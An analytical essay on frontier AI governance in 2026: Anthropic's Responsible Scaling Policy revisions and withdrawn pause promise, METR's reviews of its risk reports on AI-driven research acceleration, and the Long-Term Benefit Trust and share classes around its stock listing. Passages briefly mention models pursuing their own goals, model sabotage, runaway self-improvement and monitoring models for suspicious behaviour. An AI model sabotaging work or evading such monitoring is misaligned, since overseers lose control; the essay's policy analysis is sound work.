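OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that the company confidentially filed draft papers in June 2026 but said it might not list soon, because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. This could be a sign of patience, and it fits the view that public markets push companies to think short-term. A more commercial explanation is that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, as The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* reports. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held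 up.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026). OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and expected to burn through $45 billion in 2026. Its stock market listing is still due in 2027. On 6 December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of adding users. If that is accurate, OpenAI is already under the short-term financial pressure that listed companies face.

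A stock market listing would also reduce the stake that stockholders need to enforce the mission in court, from 2% of the company, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation, to $2 million worth of shares.

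## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Outsiders could check the promise more easily than most of OpenAI's Charter. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 and published its reasons. In November 2026 the company said it had crossed a threshold of the kind that could once have forced it to stop.

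### How the original policy worked

Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. To prevent this, Anthropic made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, later called a capability threshold, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It numbered these sets as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to wait. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this "commitment to pause the scaling" perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

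One threshold concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic (2026) says this was hard to judge. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

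Because of this doubt, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. These include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. With the safeguards in place, Anthropic could release the models without breaking its promise. It credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. It also says the cost to the company was reasonable, so the episode is stronger evidence that Anthropic will work on safeguards than that it will delay a release.

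The higher levels would have tested Anthropic's willingness to pause more, but it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about the models those levels would cover.

### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; routine testing every six months instead of three; less prescriptive test methods |
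| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause promise withdrawn; safety roadmap and risk reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; Anthropic states that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
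| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report |

Some of the early changes were routine. Anthropic admitted to a few small lapses in the first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, and then lengthened the interval between tests. Version 2.2 is harder to dismiss as routine, because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic said that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of outside users, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

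The promise to pause also had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

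This exception was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opens by presenting the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic has adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the sentence. Readers who took the opening literally thought the promise was firmer than it was.

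### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. It also drops the plan to specify safeguards two levels ahead. The 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which gave figures for deaths and dollar damage, is replaced by a general reference to the most severe potential harms.

Under version 2.2, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 also removed this requirement. It keeps only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, and Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case when a model crosses it.

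Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and an annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

The more demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that outsiders, its own employees and its models will not cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that could protect a model's weights from hostile states. Anthropic says it will work towards these standards but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

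The company replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of public document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for safety work, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on data retention. Both are much easier than achieving the security that the projects aim for.

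Risk reports are more substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its public models and some models it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve it.

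An outside expert has to review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold) and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version can't judge the report's conclusions. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and lets reviewers publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

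### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, makes delay depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
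| There is strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival is level or close behind and can't make such an argument | No promise to delay |
| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

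Anthropic's list doesn't explicitly address the case of a careless rival, and the conditions it does include don't cover it. A pause would also hurt the company most in that case.

The remaining promise still has some value. In the race payoff table, a company that keeps it accepts the 3 from mutual restraint instead of trying for 4, but refuses the 1 from holding back alone. The promise also gives rivals a reason to be careful. If Anthropic were certain to stop whatever its rivals did, a rival would gain nothing by stopping too.

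But rivals have to believe that Anthropic would notice their restraint. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in, and will then use its best judgement. Developers keep their strongest models secret, so "clear evidence" about all of them will be rare. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which any developer can do without a policy.

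### Would pausing alone leave the world less safe?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that this had not yet happened.

Suppose three rivals each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic has a 1% chance, all independent. The total chance of a catastrophe is about 5.9% if Anthropic pauses and about 6.8% if it continues. Being more careful than its rivals therefore isn't enough to make continuing the safer choice, because even a careful developer adds some risk. For continuing to be no riskier than pausing, Anthropic would have to cut each rival's chance from 2% to about 1.67%, or by roughly a sixth, through its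 research, its example or its influence on the law. It would need less influence if the dangers overlap, for instance because a terrorist refused by one model can use another.

A reduction of a sixth is not absurd, given Anthropic's influence. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. But Anthropic gained that influence by publishing a strict promise. If other companies copy the looser version, as Williams and Freund fear some will, Anthropic's influence could raise the risk instead.

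The argument also depends on how long the pause lasts. If Anthropic paused for six weeks to finish a safeguard, it would lose roughly six weeks of its lead, and its researchers could keep studying the models they already had. If it paused for several years to secure its computers against foreign intelligence agencies, it might well cease to be a frontier developer. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited period, but it withdrew the promise for both short and long pauses.

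Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND to show that the higher standards might be impossible for a company to meet alone. According to the report, SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. But Anthropic now recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4, one level lower, at the AI research threshold. SL4 may be slow and very expensive to reach, but that doesn't make it impossible, and Anthropic has not published an estimate that would let outsiders weigh the cost.

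### New information or race pressure

In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic says it recognised from the beginning, in 2023, that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

After Anthropic made the promise, governments acted slowly on AI safety, and the political mood turned towards competitiveness and growth. The thresholds also proved harder to measure than Anthropic had expected, which weakened its case for joint action. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2023, but these developments only affected whether rivals or governments would help, and the promise, as most people read it, did not depend on their help. If Anthropic expected to need their cooperation, it could have written that condition into the first paragraph.

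The timing also suggests race pressure. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The company had continued to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it wasn't avoiding the issue. Even so, it kept the promise while the burden was reasonable and revised it shortly before that burden might have become severe.

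Anthropic probably withdrew the promise because of race pressure, and the new information was probably that nobody had relieved that pressure. It could do this without permission from any outsider. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

If a company can drop a promise when its rivals don't follow, the promise is effectively a forecast of what the company will do under favourable conditions. That is somewhat useful, especially to a government judging whether its rules would meet resistance. It is much less useful to anyone relying on the company to hold back while competing with rivals, which is when a long-term mission is supposed to make a difference.

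### GovAI's case for and against

Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a risk report that admits high risk and defends the release would attract less attention. An actual pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act.

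Critics argue that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. They add that it could have made easy promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

In Anthropic's defence, Williams and Freund set out three options. The company could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception in the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

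This is a good argument for telling the truth about the policy, but it rests on the assumption that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund always thought a pause was unlikely. People who believed the promise have lost more than Williams and Freund have, and some of them have complained that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

Another defence of the withdrawal is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. With lighter consequences, the company should find it easier to be candid. Its risk reports offer some evidence on whether this has worked.

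### The risk reports under review

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of both risk reports published so far. In May, METR (2026) found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

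The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review for METR as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, a review that Anthropic could veto is much less independent than the compulsory reviews the policy describes.

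The dispute over AI research was more serious. The policy's threshold can now be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or two years of progress in one. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must be likely. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined improvement is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it about 81-fold.

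Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR assessed. The new definition excludes steady progress that would have been much slower without AI, because, Anthropic said, the threshold is supposed to detect runaway self-improvement. The change may well be an improvement, but the same company wrote the threshold, revised it and then judged whether it had been crossed.

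In the public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated that the private figures implied 1.97. So the public statement was literally true, but it left out how close the company was to the threshold of 2.

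In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

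METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. It may not apply to messier work without clear answers.

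Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Withholding it could plausibly serve safety, and it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic still deserves credit for giving METR access, since without it the public would know only the August wording.

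### What followed from crossing the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR's findings, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows expected acceleration to count.

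This modestly supports the argument about incentives. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had crossed a threshold, before it had to and when the consequences were light. But it did so in an amended filing for its stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. METR had also just made the subject hard to avoid. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

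Crossing the threshold puts the company's own plans into effect. Anthropic must complete its ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It must also assess its models' tendencies systematically, become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so, and publish its progress, subject to external review. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and more reports would follow.

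It is less clear whether the stricter rules on reviewing a whole risk report now apply. They cover models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic crossed it because of its expected pace of progress and did not name a model. The next risk report is due by February 2027.

The consequences Zinner reports do not include a delay in development. Version 3.4 would require Anthropic to delay only if it had clear evidence that it was ahead or strong evidence that its close rivals were safe. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had reached it, the company would have had to have matching safeguards in place, stop, or publicly invoke the exception in that version's footnote.

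## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock-market listing

Before Anthropic's board could withdraw the promise to pause, it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its board. Anthropic later rewrote its voting rules to prepare for its first public sale of shares, in November 2026, which was the largest listing on record. The new rules keep outside investors from taking control but also give the company's seven founders more power, some of which apparently came from the trust.

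### How the trust works

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation. That form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but it doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. Directors tend to listen to whoever can replace them, so Anthropic gave that power to people who would not profit from misusing it.

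In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the mechanism. All three advised Anthropic on it, two as partners of a law firm and the third as a Yale law professor. The company created a class of shares, Class T, that lets the trust elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised certain sums. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

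The trust now holds a single Class T share, which the trustees vote as a unit. They can't sell it, and it gives them no part of Anthropic's profits (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). A trustee who supports delaying a product therefore loses nothing if the share price falls.

The trust has five places. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trustees fill them by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Investors have no vote on who joins, which makes the trust hard for them to capture. But the public has no vote either, and a trustee who falls out with the other four may not be reappointed.

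Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### An empty seat and a change of trustees

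In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. The trust's appointees then held four of the seven seats. The other three appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Jay Kreps, a software executive who resigned from the board in May.

The trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The seat was also empty at the end of that month, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. So three years after Anthropic created the trust, the trust's majority on the board had lasted a few weeks.

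During the delay, chief executive Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the trust's three directors from the other three, because the certificate of incorporation then in force let him break ties on the board. The trustees may have had trouble finding someone suitable, since people who know the AI industry well often have a conflict of interest. Loops presumes that Kreps left because of such a conflict. Even so, five months is a long time to leave the deciding vote with the executive whom the trust is supposed to help oversee.

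The trustees themselves have changed too. The five who started in 2023 came mostly from AI safety research and from charities that try to do the most good per dollar. One of them, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, was still a trustee in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the others:

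- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

The fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, in January, but he was no longer on the list.

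Anthropic promises investors that its trustees will have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The October trustees are strong on national security and public policy, but none made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Former senior officials may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they will need to rely on outside experts or the company's own staff to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

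### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to register its shares for sale, describes a structure that the company calls "novel", with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote, split among them | Yes |
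| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't pick. The founders' majority in that vote was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that no Anthropic leader had held extra votes before, and that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. The founders needed a special share to get a majority because the seven of them together own only roughly a tenth of the company, with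 about 240 million Class A shares each.

Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the company sells. They decide how to cast it by majority, so four of them can control the result. If they can't reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders lose their share of the vote after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company. If only three remain, two of them could control the general vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

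The trust's share has no expiry date, and Anthropic expects the trust to outlast the founders. Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms as further protection, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace the directors whom stockholders elect.

### The seventh director

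Anthropic says that the trust elects a majority of the board, but that majority depends on a director the trust can't choose alone. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

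If the committee refuses, it can send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. This is one use of the Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The committee has no such power when the trust removes the seventh director for misconduct.

Loops, who described the certificate in force before the listing, lists four directors elected by the trust and mentions no requirement that the founders or the staff agree to the fourth. The listing therefore appears to have weakened the trust by requiring one of those groups to agree before it can appoint a majority of the board. An agreement on how the trust votes was still unpublished in October, so Anthropic may have restricted the trust privately before the listing.

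Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors choose its board nominees. It exempts "controlled companies", in which one party can elect most of the board, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee. This lets a founder help decide whether the trust gets control of the board, even though the exemption depends on the trust having that control.

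### If the trustees wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic expects a new model to earn $10 billion in its first six months. The trustees want to delay its release by six months to improve its safeguards, and the founders want to release it now.

The trustees have no general power to order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can advise the company, and it receives advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can also stop company decisions. The Responsible Scaling Policy does give it one such veto, over decisions that depend heavily on rivals'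 models being just as risky, but that veto depends on the board's continued support for the policy.

In most cases, then, the trustees would have to work through the directors. If the trust's three directors want the delay and the three elected by stockholders don't, the result depends on the seventh seat.

| Seventh seat | Votes for delay | Votes for release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 3 | Release, if the chief executive still breaks ties |
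| Held by someone the founders accepted | 3 or 4 | 4 or 3 | Depends on that director |
| Held by the trust's choice, after employees overruled the committee | 4 | 3 | Delay |

The trust could replace any of its own three directors who sided with the founders, but it could not replace the seventh director without the committee or the employees. The founders' 50.1% gives them no power to remove the trust's three directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to "go through the effort of removing directors", and might not be able to remove a majority.

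If the trust won four votes, the board could order the delay and dismiss Amodei if he refused. The founders could then threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. OpenAI's directors gave in to a similar threat in 2023.

At Anthropic, employees could decide the outcome twice, first by voting on the seventh director and then by staying or leaving. Giving them a formal vote has advantages, since many joined for the company's mission, some understand the risks better than any trustee, and an open vote is more orderly than a threat to resign. The Class E shares carry no financial rights, but many employees also own ordinary stock or options, so a vote to delay the model could cost them money. Of the groups in the dispute, the trustees are the only one Anthropic has tried to keep independent of the share price, but they can't win without support from others.

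### Overruling the trust

Abolishing the trust would be more serious than defeating it in one board vote. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown it could do anything stockholders disliked.

Some accounts say stockholders need an 85% vote to override the trust. Loops found no provision for such an override in the certificate in force in early October. Under that certificate, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published.

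If there is an 85% rule and it applies to the general vote, the listing has made it easier to meet. The founders already have 50.1%, so they would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the votes held by everyone else. Without the founders' special share, a group with the same holdings would have to persuade a much larger proportion of the other stockholders. The founders could also block any attempt by investors to abolish the trust, so it is well protected against investors but much less so against the founders.

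Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The procedure for the seventh director allows this, and it has no 85% threshold. The trust would still exist, but it would have only three directors of its own and no majority. This is probably a more realistic danger than abolition, because abolishing the trust would be a public scandal, while rejecting a nominee could pass for an ordinary disagreement about qualifications.

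### The listing and the computing bill

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reports that this was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The offering raised about $81 billion, more than the previous record of $75 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) attributes to SpaceX. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, up 17%, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). They fell to $88.91 the next day.

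Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. This sale and the extra shares bought by the banks that ran the offering brought the total raised to nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that people who bought Class A shares would usually have no influence on stockholder decisions or board elections, "regardless of how they vote". It also disclosed its directors' duties beyond profit and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors could not later complain that they had expected a company run only for profit.

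Investors still paid more than the expected price, which suggests that they didn't think the mission would cost them much. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Lawyers write a prospectus to avoid lawsuits, so it is unlikely to contain bold promises, but a company that expected to make expensive sacrifices would also have a legal reason to warn investors about them.

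The money will help to pay for computing power. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, slightly less than it owes under these contracts, and it also has to pay staff. However, revenue had grown 45% in three months, so the gap may already have closed.

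Anthropic could afford the six-month delay in the example, and the listing has made such a delay easier to afford. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Adding the $117 billion gives about $248 billion, enough to cover three and a half years of payments at the first year's rate, even with no revenue. Losing $10 billion would hurt the company but would not threaten its survival.

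A longer pause would be harder to fund, because the same $248 billion covers only about 28% of the total commitments and Anthropic is counting on years of rapid growth to pay for the rest. It has promised the money to suppliers, who can put pressure on it without votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting shares. Zinner explains that suppliers have separate contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries release further payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision about safety. Still, the trust and the founders' share only protect Anthropic's directors from stockholders, and don't reduce what the company owes its suppliers.

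### Protection from investors, and power for seven founders

In its filing, Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument is partly convincing, because a hedge fund can't buy up shares and force faster releases, and nobody can take over the company by outbidding the founders. The founders can also plan for the longer term, since they no longer have to worry that one bad quarter will cost them control. The executives in Graham and colleagues' survey, by contrast, worried about missing earnings forecasts.

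The founders have a financial interest of their own. At $83 a share, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would still reduce each founder's wealth by about $400 million. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $70 billion, or 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. These are large sacrifices, and good evidence that the founders care about more than money. They are weaker evidence that the founders are patient about AI, since a founder who plans to give a fortune away has a reason to make it as large as possible.

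Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that seem to support founder control. Shares in technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the most promising companies are best able to insist on such terms, so founders' extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Ritter also measured returns to shareholders, which are a poor guide to how carefully founders treat everyone else.

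The law professor Jesse Fried objects to guardians who are hard to remove. His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board to protect its social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever in response. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much they damaged the parent company, and could not easily be removed.

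Fried worries about harm to shareholders, but for a company that may affect everyone, willingness to hurt them is part of a guardian's appeal. His point about accountability applies more to Anthropic's founders than to its trustees. The trustees can do little without others' agreement, whereas four founders can decide every general vote for as long as they like. American voters can remove a president after four years, but neither the public nor Anthropic's other stockholders have a comparable way to remove the founders as a group.

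The founders' votes also don't protect the company from competitive pressure. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause while its shares were still private, so stock-market investors couldn't have forced it to. The company blamed competition, which affects a founder with 50.1% of the votes as much as one with 2%. Insulation from investors might even increase the pressure to race, if it makes the founders more confident that AI is safest in their hands.

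Some outside checks remain. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish its finances regularly, and Gadinis expects it will have to answer many more questions about its conduct. The listing also lets stockholders sue over the company's public benefit with a smaller stake of $2 million (about 24,000 shares at the offer price), though Delaware's courts would probably side with the directors.

### Evidence from other companies

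No company quite like Anthropic has existed long enough to study, but economists and lawyers have examined two of the ideas behind its structure.

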